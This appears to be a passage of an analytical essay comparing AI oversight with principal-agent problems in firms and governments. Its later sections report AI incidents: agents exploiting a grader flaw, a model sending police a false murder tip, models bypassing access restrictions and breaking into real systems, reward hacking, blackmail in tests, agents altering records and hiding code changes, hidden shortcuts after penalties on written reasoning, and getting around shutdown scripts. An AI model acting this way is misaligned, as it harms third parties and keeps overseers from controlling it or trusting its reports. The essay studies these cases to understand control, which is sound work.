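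The sales target failed as we would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the building contractor. The bank could count accounts more easily than it could tell whether customers needed them, and employees found they could open an account without the customer's involvement.

The failure of control is more surprising. Wiener thought that organisations go wrong when orders come down and no reports go back up, but at Wells Fargo the reports did go up. One internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague" in 2004, and another said a year later that it was "spiraling out of control". The division's top managers had known since 2002, but they refused to change the sales model and told the bank's management and board that individual employees were to blame. Their division brought in more than half of the bank's revenue, so the information reached people who could have acted on it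 but benefited from the targets. Employees also changed customers' contact details so that the customers wouldn't hear about the accounts or answer satisfaction surveys.

Several things limited the damage. The fraud needed thousands of people, any of whom could talk to a reporter. Customers could notice a card they hadn't ordered or a fee they didn't owe. The bank had no power over the newspaper, the city attorney or the courts. The fraud also couldn't grow much, because an account that nobody uses earns very little. Customers lost money and some had their credit ratings damaged, but a payment could repair most of this harm. Even so, outsiders took 14 years to stop something that senior managers knew about from the start, and we can study the case only because somebody exposed it.

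### Grace's argument about corporations

Grace challenged the whole case for AI catastrophe by restating the standard argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". In this version, companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly human goals. A company that seeks only revenue might make money for years before it has enough influence to harm society blatantly. Companies also have far more intelligence at their disposal than any individual, so they should gradually gain control of the future. It would follow that corporations will very probably ruin the future. Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but people do not generally think those problems will end the world.

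An argument "proves too much" if the same reasoning would also lead to a false conclusion. Grace anticipated the replies that people inside companies can rein them in, and that companies aren't clever or consistent enough to be so dangerous. Anyone who gives either reply has to add it to the argument about AI and show that AI systems differ from companies on that point.

The fact that companies haven't destroyed civilisation is only moderately strong evidence that they couldn't. If they had a 1% chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have had a 22% chance of surviving the last 150 years, roughly the age of the large industrial corporation. If the annual risk were 0.1%, the chance of survival would have been 86%. The record therefore counts against a high annual risk but hardly at all against a risk of 0.1%, which would still add up to nearly 10% over a century.

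### What companies can't do

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky considered whether companies have each of the abilities that could make an AI system dangerous. A company is far better than any individual at work that it can divide into many parts. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But a company is hardly better than its best employee at work that has to happen in one person's head. If Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have chosen its strongest player, who would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

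Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* makes a similar point using Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that think faster, minds that think better, and large groups of minds that work together. Companies come closest to the third, but Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for groups much more powerful than any that exist.

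Companies also consist of people with interests of their own. Yudkowsky imagined a firm that gains by having a rival's chief executive murdered. Most of the gain would go to the shareholders, while the employees who arranged the murder would risk prison. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because he fears a lawsuit. Tobacco companies have treated their customers very callously, but their employees would presumably object to a plan that killed everybody, themselves included. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn people into paperclips.

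A company also has no clear way of becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity. It faces rivals of its own size, larger alliances, governments and the public, all of whom think about as fast as it does and are at least as clever. If it tries to outgrow them by hiring, it takes on more people who only partly share its aims and must devote a larger share of its effort to coordinating them. An advanced AI system might escape these limits by thinking faster, running many cooperating copies of itself, or improving its own design.

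These replies explain why a company with a bad objective usually fails to do irreparable harm. But Grace's main point still stands, because each reply adds something that the general argument lacked. Most of the differences Yudkowsky points to are traits of a hypothetical superintelligence, so someone worried about a particular system has to show that it has those traits. Yudkowsky would add that if it does, the example of companies gives us no reason to think it harmless.

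Grace's comparison will also become less reassuring if companies replace employees with AI agents. Many of the restraints at Wells Fargo depended on employees who could talk to the press or go to prison. A bank that made this change would still be a corporation in law, but the safe record of corporations would be little guide to how it would behave.

### Governments as a comparison

If we want to learn from powerful human organisations, we should include governments, which are the most powerful and have much worse records than companies. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported inflated harvests to please their superiors, and the state took grain based on those figures. Tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961. The state used the reported harvest as a proxy for the real one, and the officials who knew the difference had good reason to keep quiet.

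Governments have also built thousands of nuclear weapons and come close to using them by mistake. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite warning system to report incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. He exercised responsibility, which Wiener had distinguished from being used as a part of an organisation.

Companies have a better record partly because governments restrain them, for example by not letting them keep nuclear weapons. The English East India Company was restrained far less than Wells Fargo. It governed much of India, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 250,000. It kept collecting land tax in Bengal during the famine of 1770, which killed at least a million people and perhaps many more. The British government took over its territories in 1858.

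This history is good evidence that an organisation with poor objectives and no effective correction can do enormous harm. But no government has ever ruled everybody or lasted for ever, so there have always been people outside it or after it who could recover. Someone who predicts a permanent loss of control to AI has to explain why that would no longer be true.

### Fear of capitalism

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang drew a different conclusion from the resemblance between AI and companies. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed he wrote that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism", a line quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017). Chiang thought that technology billionaires expect an AI to stop at nothing because they stop at nothing themselves and unconsciously assume that it will behave the same way.

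The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted the resemblance and gave the example of Facebook. Its employees know that users enjoy meaningful relationships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. He objected to using the resemblance to dismiss AI risk. Stars and fusion power plants work by the same mechanism, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that because stars are the real fusion plants, there will never be fusion power.

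Alexander is right that a shared mechanism can't make the newer case less likely. If anything, the newer case becomes more likely, because the older one shows that the mechanism works. He also pointed out that the worry didn't start in Silicon Valley, and named Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, as one of its originators. Wiener's paper on the bottle factory is even older, and appeared about a decade before the name "Silicon Valley" was in use. The worry could also be correct even if people had bad motives for believing it.

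Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. They said Chiang's subject was capitalism, that he used the fear of AI to show what is wrong with companies, and that people can worry about both. This defends much of the essay, but Chiang also made a claim about AI. He wrote that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that we could just as reasonably imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems that no human can follow. That is a fair criticism of anyone who is sure what a superintelligence would do. But if we can't tell which kind we will get, we shouldn't be calm, because we have no grounds for expecting one of the safe ones.

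### AI models as social technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi (the statistician whose notebook expressed doubts about cybernetics) and James Evans compared AI models with institutions for another purpose in *Science* in 2025. They argued that large models are a new kind of cultural and social technology and should not be thought of primarily as intelligent agents. They likened the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, though it leaves a great deal out. A language model does something similar with an enormous amount of text.

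If they are right, the weak premise in the argument about AI is that the system is a powerful optimiser. A library doesn't try to achieve anything, however much knowledge it holds. Their description is a better fit for a model that answers a single question than for one that works as an agent over many steps, because such an agent can be an optimising system in Flint's sense.

A social technology can also be an optimiser. Wiener's "machines of flesh and blood" were bureaus and armies, and the East India Company's tax office both processed information and pursued revenue. Printing, markets and bureaucracies changed who held power and what people believed, and societies needed new laws and professions to cope with them. Comparing AI to these technologies is most useful because it suggests that harm can come from how people use a technology, even if no system pursues the wrong goal.

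### Agency rent

Economists have studied the hiring of agents in much more detail than whether companies might end the world. One of their measures is *agency rent*, the amount an agent gains beyond the pay it would need to take the job, because the principal cannot fully observe or direct it.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a gold mine whose owner can't see whether her worker tries hard. A good result is worth $2,000 to her and a bad one $500. The chance of a good result is two thirds if the worker tries hard and one third if he doesn't. We can assume the effort costs him the equivalent of $10.

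If the owner could watch him, she would pay him $10 to try hard. As she can't, she pays a bonus *w* when the result is good and nothing when it is bad. He will try hard if

(2/3) × *w* − 10 ≥ (1/3) × *w*

which means that *w* must be at least $30. (The paper sets the bonus at $100, but on its own figures $30 is enough.) He then receives $20 on average for effort that costs him $10, and the other $10 is his agency rent. The owner is still much better off. The mine yields $1,500 on average when he tries and $1,000 when he doesn't, so she keeps $1,480 after paying him instead of $1,000.

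She can even get rid of the rent if she can fine him. Suppose she pays a bonus of $20 for a good result and takes $10 from him for a bad one. On average, he receives $10 if he makes an effort, which only just covers his trouble, and nothing if he doesn't. But this works only if he has $10 to lose and somebody will make him pay it.

### Hanson's child monarch

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profits or reducing complaints to the police. Over time these measures diverge from what people want, companies profit by manipulating customers, and people slowly lose the ability to change course. Some systems also seek influence for its own sake, and may eventually stop obeying all at once.

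The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is a prediction about agents, and that it doesn't fit what economists have found. If we do twice as much through an agent and get twice as much out of it, we should expect to lose about twice as much to agency problems, so we still come out ahead. By that reasoning, a hundred gold mines would pay out $1,000 in rents, and their owner would gain $48,000. Christiano's story requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that we end up worse off than if we had never used agents.

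Hanson's list of what makes agents harder to manage, drawn from this research, includes actions and information that the principal can't see, results that depend heavily on luck, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. It does not include greater intelligence. Economists typically assume that agents reason perfectly in every situation, and still find that rents are modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom, and doubted that the child would be worse off for choosing more capable people.

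Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* responds with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England came to the throne at twelve, and his protector deposed him, became Richard III and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, was ten when his chief minister removed him after 36 days. Armstrong concluded that economists find modest losses because they study places where courts and rivals punish agents who go too far. He argued that Hanson's argument depends on such institutions being able to restrain AI as well, and left open whether they could.

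Readers of Armstrong's post noticed that he had selected monarchs who lost their thrones. To show that a large difference in ability makes delegation more dangerous, we would need to know whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. Another reader pointed out that Hanson was talking about the average agent, whereas Christiano's worry might need only one very powerful agent to go wrong. Hanson's evidence also comes from a theory in which every agent reasons perfectly, so we can't use it to predict what happens when agents become cleverer.

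The gold mine example shows how both men could be right about the cases they had in mind. So far the worker could only choose whether to try hard, but suppose he can also find the gold, keep all $2,000 of it and leave. A $30 bonus won't stop him. If the police catch half of all thieves and return the gold, the fine has to be at least $1,940 for handing over the gold to pay as well as stealing it. If he is clever enough to get away with it nine times out of ten, the fine has to be at least $17,700. The worker's intelligence, harmless when he could only choose how hard to dig, does a great deal of harm once it helps him avoid being caught. This fits Hanson's own list of what makes agents harder to manage, which includes hidden actions.

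### What the models of agents leave out

The gold mine example also shows how much the results of such models depend on details. The rent disappeared when we allowed fines, and the owner could lose nearly everything when we allowed theft. Economists build each model for a particular job and setting, so a finding about salesmen on commission may not hold for managers with share options, let alone for AI agents. We therefore can't use existing models to tell how large the rents of AI agents will be.

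In most of these models the principal also knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one he chooses. This assumption excludes the accidents that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind. Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine asked to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It does so with a new chemical process that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. An economist could add such an action to a model and assume that the principal hasn't thought of it. The model would then produce a disaster, but only because the economist had put one in, so we couldn't use it to estimate how likely people are to overlook such an action.

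Economists rarely model an agent who is cleverer than the principal, because they seldom need to. When they do study a difference in ability, it is usually between a sophisticated firm and a confused customer, with the firm as principal. Nearly all principal-agent models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. This is reasonable for AI systems about as capable as people, and probably for more capable ones if people have other AI systems they can trust to help with enforcement. It would be a poor assumption about a system that no institution could restrain.

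Agency rent is also too narrow to capture what Christiano fears, because it measures what agents gain from the job and not how they later use those gains. For example, a guard could save his wages, buy a gun and shoot his employer without ever earning any agency rent.

Even small rents can shift power if agents save them. Suppose people own $500 of capital and spend everything it earns, while AI agents start with nothing, keep $1 a year in rent and reinvest it at 5%. After 67 years the agents own as much as the people do. Hanson recognised that AI systems might come to own most capital this way, but treated this as a separate and familiar concern. It also requires that AI agents can hold property, or control it in practice, and that they last long enough to save, which they can't do if their owners delete them after each task.

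The economic research neither refutes nor supports Christiano, but it does identify facts that would matter, such as how well people can monitor AI agents, how complex their tasks are, and how easily one agent can replace another. Competition between agents could keep rents low, just as miners competing for a job will accept lower pay.

### Whether markets discipline AI agents

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, built an economic model specifically for AI agents. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In the model, each firm gives its AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides this between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent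 chooses the split that maximises

*m* × profit + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

where *b* is the capacity it diverts to the unauthorised task, ψ is the weight it puts on that task, and *b*₀ determines how quickly the task's appeal fades. The factor *m* is the share of profits that people can expect to keep. It is below 1 because diversion can cause a loss for the whole economy, for instance when one firm's agent attacks another firm's systems. With total diversion *X*, the probability of this common loss is

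*q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*)

where a larger ξ means a more fragile economy.

Diverting capacity has two opposing effects on agents' incentive to do useful work. Pinter calls the first price discipline. Useful AI work becomes scarce, and because people and AI work together, firms also want fewer workers and wages fall. Both changes make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. In Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity raises the value of one more unit of it by 74%. The second effect makes useful work less attractive to agents. More diversion makes the common loss more likely, and that loss would wipe out profits but leave the agent's test score untouched.

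When the second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle into quite different states. In Pinter's example, where a common loss would destroy 99% of output, there are three. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas, with output set to 1 when nothing is diverted and no loss occurs.

| Capacity that agents divert | Chance of a common loss | Average output after losses |
|---|---|---|
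| 3% | 14% | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.17 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.02 |

Agents who expect little diversion divert little because they expect profits to survive, while those who expect a great deal divert nearly everything because profits look worthless to them. The middle state is unstable because a small error in agents' expectations moves the economy away from it. Pinter chose these figures to illustrate that more than one state is possible, and a less fragile economy has only one.

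In the model, each firm that buys AI capacity takes the risk of a common loss as given and ignores how much its own agent adds to that risk. With a single industry, firms therefore buy too much capacity under the model's conditions, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. Moving a little spending from capacity to checking the agents' work would also help. With two industries, the result about capacity can reverse. In one of Pinter's examples, more AI capacity at device makers raises the price of software, which draws the software firms' agents back to useful work.

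Pinter prompted four language models, three times each, for plausible figures. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with a chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3% over a year. All twelve sets of answers lead to a single state. This is weak evidence, because the low rate of diversion came mostly from the language models' answers rather than from Pinter's equations. The language models also generated 36 other scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%.

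Price discipline doesn't depend on the agent being a machine. A manager who cares about both profits and a pet project has the same reason to return to work when the firm's output becomes more valuable. The dangerous feedback is less likely with human agents, though, because it requires the agent's reward to survive the disaster. Pinter notes that it disappears if the loss reduces the agent's reward as much as it reduces profits. A bank manager would share in the loss because his savings, pension and family are in the same economy as everyone else's, while an AI's reward may be a test score that the loss doesn't affect. The model also assumes that agents care about their owners' profits to begin with, and making them care is the part of the problem that developers have to solve.

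### When both principal and agent are AI

Rauba and colleagues apply the theory of agents to teams in which one AI system delegates tasks to others. They find the same unequal knowledge and differing goals in these teams that LaCroix described. An AI agent might read 500 pages and send its supervisor a one-page summary. The supervisor can process only a limited amount of text at once, and there would be little point in delegating if it read all 500 pages itself. It also can't work out what the agent is trying to do by examining the agent's billions of internal numbers.

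Economists distinguish *hidden action*, as when an employee does little work after being hired, from *hidden information*, as when someone sells a used car without mentioning its faults. Rauba and colleagues find both in what AI researchers call scheming, where a system secretly pursues a goal that its principal doesn't share. A system that secretly sabotages its task is like the idle employee. One that behaves well until people trust it, and only then pursues its own goal, is like the car with a hidden fault. The distinction matters because better monitoring helps with the employee, but the buyer of the car needs a good inspection before the sale.

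Their main recommendation is *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested agents do what the designer wants. A designer can limit what agents can do, or change what they gain by doing it. Limits should carry over to AI quite well, since an agent without access to the company's bank account can't empty it. Rewards are harder to carry over, because a principal who doesn't know what an AI agent wants doesn't know what to offer it, whereas the bonus at the gold mine works because the worker wants money. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be.

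They expect the theory to fit AI agents better than it fits people, because developers train these agents to optimise an objective. They report no experiments of their own, and an earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In 2023 Phelps and Ranson put agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into a simple online shopping task, and found that both overrode their principals' objectives. But GPT-4, the more capable model, adjusted its behaviour less than GPT-3.5 did when the principal knew more or less. Both models are old, and their successors may behave differently. Still, an agent that acts the same way whether or not anyone can see what it does will not respond to better monitoring as an idle miner would.

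## What depends on how the system is built

Economists' work on hired agents suggests what to ask about an AI system, but the answers depend on how the system differs from an employee. It works faster and needs fewer people to get things done, and its operator can run many copies of it. Its developers can retrain it, test it thousands of times from the same starting point, and read every number inside it, although they mostly can't tell what the numbers mean. Some of these differences make Wiener's problems worse, while others give a principal powers that no employer has had over staff.

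### Speed and copies

When an employee finds a way to cheat, the idea usually spreads slowly, because he has to trust the colleagues he tells. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded their work, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. DeepMind had told the agents not to cheat, but 14% did. A quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

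Speed makes control harder, since a supervisor who checked once an hour could have missed the whole episode. Copying makes coordination riskier, because agents that run on the same model tend to share its weaknesses. But more agents reported cheating than cheated, which is good news for developers who use AI systems to check one another. General theory gave reason to expect that a successful trick would spread among agents that could communicate, but nobody could have worked out the 27 minutes or the 14% from it.

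### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its own models. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which the company's research models produce output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can raise an alarm or pause the job.

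A job needs permission from OpenAI's servers each time it asks a model for more output. To stop a job, Control Room marks it as terminated, and the servers refuse its next request. The delay in stopping a job comes from a cache that temporarily stores permissions already granted, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests.

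OpenAI had reason to build this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

Wiener explained in 1960 why people need to be able to intervene in time, so the need for such a system could be foreseen from general theory, though a figure that depends on a cache could not. The switch also doesn't need the model's cooperation, whereas in the shutdown-resistance experiments the model could often get around the script meant to stop it.

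Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the job can do. If an agent takes one action every five seconds, it could take seven more after the order to stop, and 10,000 copies could take 70,000. That would hardly matter if they were working on proofs, but if they were sending emails, the emails couldn't be recalled. The switch also works only because the models run on OpenAI's computers. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can't stop the copies that other people run, even if its model has the same flaw as OpenAI's.

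### The false police tip

The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a case in which noticing took much longer. The company had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a false tip, saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

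Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A temporary office worker given the same list would almost certainly have known not to invent a witness to a murder. As in the example of the robot and the vase, the instructions left out something a person would take for granted, but a language model has very probably been trained on enough text to infer it.

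Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The model had sent it 72 days earlier, a delay about 180,000 times as long as OpenAI's system takes to stop a job. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but it did little damage because their system had treated the tip as spam and no detective ever worked on it.

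Anthropic described three other kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases, the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

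Much of this was predictable from general theory. Lists of prohibitions have gaps, an agent with a task has a reason to get past whatever blocks it, and a principal who isn't watching finds out late. But the theory gave no reason to expect that the harm would be minimal. The same gap in the instructions could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person if the tip had been more convincing and the spam filter less strict.

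### Inspecting and testing

Anthropic could also use the same logs that went unread for ten weeks to reconstruct what the model had done. Few employers have a full record of everything their staff read, wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of such records after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, and Claude had been told so, but a set-up mistake connected them to the internet.

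A first search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but missed a set of records that had also involved internet access. Those contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending five minutes on each flagged record would need about 380 years of full-time work.

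Inspection on this scale makes control much easier, and an AI system does most of it. But people still have to know where to look, as the missed incident shows, and the inspection happens after the event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check, in which a program looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A bank could screen payments in a similar way, but not everything an employee might do.

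Developers can also repeat a test exactly, whereas an employer can't rerun the same situation to measure how often an employee would misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 the same hacking exercise 43 times, asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In this case the test itself caused the harm, because the institute had left internet access on.

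Developers can use repeated runs to put an upper limit on how often a failure occurs. If a model failed once in every 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs in a row would be free of failures only about 5% of the time, so a developer who sees 3,000 clean runs can be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower than 1 in 1,000. But that limit applies only to the conditions tested. Engineers who test an aircraft wing know which forces it will meet, while an AI agent may meet conditions that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out a plan for structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a training run, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

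### Reward hacking and retraining

A developer who finds bad behavior in a model can retrain it and give every user the corrected version, whereas a bank has to persuade its employees one by one. Reward hacking, a form of cheating, is a good test of how well this works. The security company Gray Swan ranked 20 models by how often they cheated in this way on everyday tasks. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8% of trials and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%.

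That is a nearly 80-fold difference between two language models that companies sell for much the same purposes. Goodhart's law and the theorems about incomplete objectives apply equally to both models, so they can't explain the difference. The cause must be how the companies built and trained the models, or how each model responds to this particular test. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

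Other failures have become rarer too. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published tests, gives a failure rate of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on one test of destructive actions and 0.8% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. The improvement was smaller when testers wrote the start of the model's response. Mythos Preview then behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. So the newer model seems much less likely to start acting destructively, but it still often continues if something else starts it off.

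Even a very low rate can produce many cases when a model has many copies. In Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos Preview got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, but at that rate a billion responses could still include up to 100,000 cases.

Retraining helps most when developers know where a behaviour came from. Anthropic believes that Claude models resorted to blackmail in its tests because they had learned from online text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says the behaviour is gone from newer models. However, a model can lose one bad behaviour and still have others that nobody has tested for. Researchers who followed up the blackmail work for Anthropic's alignment blog collected newer failures, in which agents altered records, hid a code change,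 mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting for them.

Training that teaches a model one kind of misconduct can also lead to others. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks taken from Claude's real training. Without being trained to, it then also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, the model still cheated, but the other misconduct mostly did not follow. No theorem about incomplete objectives would have led anyone to try this remedy.

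### Penalising what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it. Employers can't read their employees' thoughts this way, though what a model writes may not be what determines its actions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed a larger share of them, while the drop in openly discussed cases would have looked like a great improvement.

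A small example shows why this could happen. Suppose honest work earns a model 5 points on average and a shortcut earns 10, and that mentioning the shortcut costs *f* points. The model can then earn

- 5 by working honestly
- 10 − *f* by taking the shortcut and mentioning it
- 10 by taking the shortcut silently

If *f* is more than 5, the model does better by working honestly than by taking a shortcut and admitting it. But however large *f* becomes, the model does best by taking the shortcut and not disclosing it. To make honest work the best option, the developer has to penalise the shortcut itself, which requires a way to detect it that doesn't rely on the model's admission.

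Holmstrom and Milgrom could have predicted the direction of this result in 1991, since the penalty fell on the part of the behaviour that was easy to measure. The example implies that a perfect optimiser would take every shortcut without mentioning it. Google's model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts after the penalty, so the theory greatly overstates the effect if we read it as a forecast. How far a model moves towards hiding its shortcuts depends on how long it is trained, how large the penalty is, and how much it needs to write things down to solve the task.

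The problem and one of its remedies also apply to people. If an airline punished pilots for admitting mistakes, they would soon report fewer of them. In the United States, pilots can report their own errors to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will often waive the penalty for an unintentional violation. Google similarly avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

### The people a system needs

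The false police tip, unlike the fraud at Wells Fargo, needed no employee's cooperation, so nobody had a chance to refuse. AI agents at DeepMind reported cheating, which suggests that AI systems can sometimes object when no employee is in a position to.

AI systems still depend on people in other ways. People supply their chips and electricity, pay for them and let them run. Developers also still need people to build the next system. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Parts of the work are becoming automated, but "humans remain involved". These people can notice problems and stop the work, which makes control easier. We can use general theory to explain why this dependence matters, as in the argument about governments that no longer need their citizens' work, but not to predict how much of the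 research people will be doing in two years.

### Three views of whether people can control AI

These differences bear on the dispute over how easy AI is to control, which people sometimes treat as a question about AI in general. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI is easier to control than people are. Most people turn out reasonably decent, even though parents, teachers and employers can influence their brains only from outside, through words, pay and punishment. Developers, by contrast, can read and change every number in an AI system. Belrose and Pope put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%.

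Their argument depends on how training works. For each number *w* in a network, the training procedure calculates how a small change in *w* would affect the loss *L*, a measure of how badly the network is doing, and then makes the change

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is a small step size. An employer who could do this would be adjusting every connection in a worker's brain after every task. Belrose and Pope thought that a secret plot would not survive it, because the plot would occupy parts of the network that could be helping with the task, and training would take them apart and reuse them.

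In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drew the opposite conclusion from the same procedure. They wrote that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. A bridge designer knows what each part is for, but nobody chose the billions of numbers in a language model for a purpose they could explain. Developers understand the process that adjusts the numbers much better than they understand the result. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce systems that behave well in training but have other goals, and they think a sufficiently powerful system of this kind would kill everyone.

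The formula changes each number in the network according to its effect on the loss, whatever the number means. Training therefore weakens tendencies that make the loss worse and strengthens those that improve it, including undetected cheating. If a tendency never affects the loss in any training task, the formula does not directly change it, and whether it survives depends on what else uses the same parts of the network. Belrose and Pope are right that developers have an extraordinarily precise tool, but its results depend on how well the loss measures what developers want.

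Google's accident is some evidence against the more confident parts of their essay, because training removed the admission more readily than the conduct. The fall in destructive actions between Claude models supports their view, as does some progress in working out what the numbers mean. Researchers at Anthropic examined an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a pattern of internal activity they called "desperation", which rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely, according to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*. A developer who can detect such a pattern can watch for it, which an employer cannot do with staff. But that is one pattern in one model, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee. General theory explains why such a trend would be dangerous,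 but it did not predict the trend or its pace, since new methods of training or inspection might have made oversight easier.

Some critics of Belrose and Pope accept much of what they say about present systems. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people, but worried about systems far beyond that. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* adds that first scientific theories often fail when tested, and that a developer whose theory fails with a lethal system can't retrain it and try again. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, asked in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* whether everyone could agree in advance to disregard their essay if developers started training powerful AI in a meaningfully different way. That is a fair request,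 and it applies to part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument too. If developers learned to design capable systems part by part, the complaint that AI systems are grown would no longer apply.

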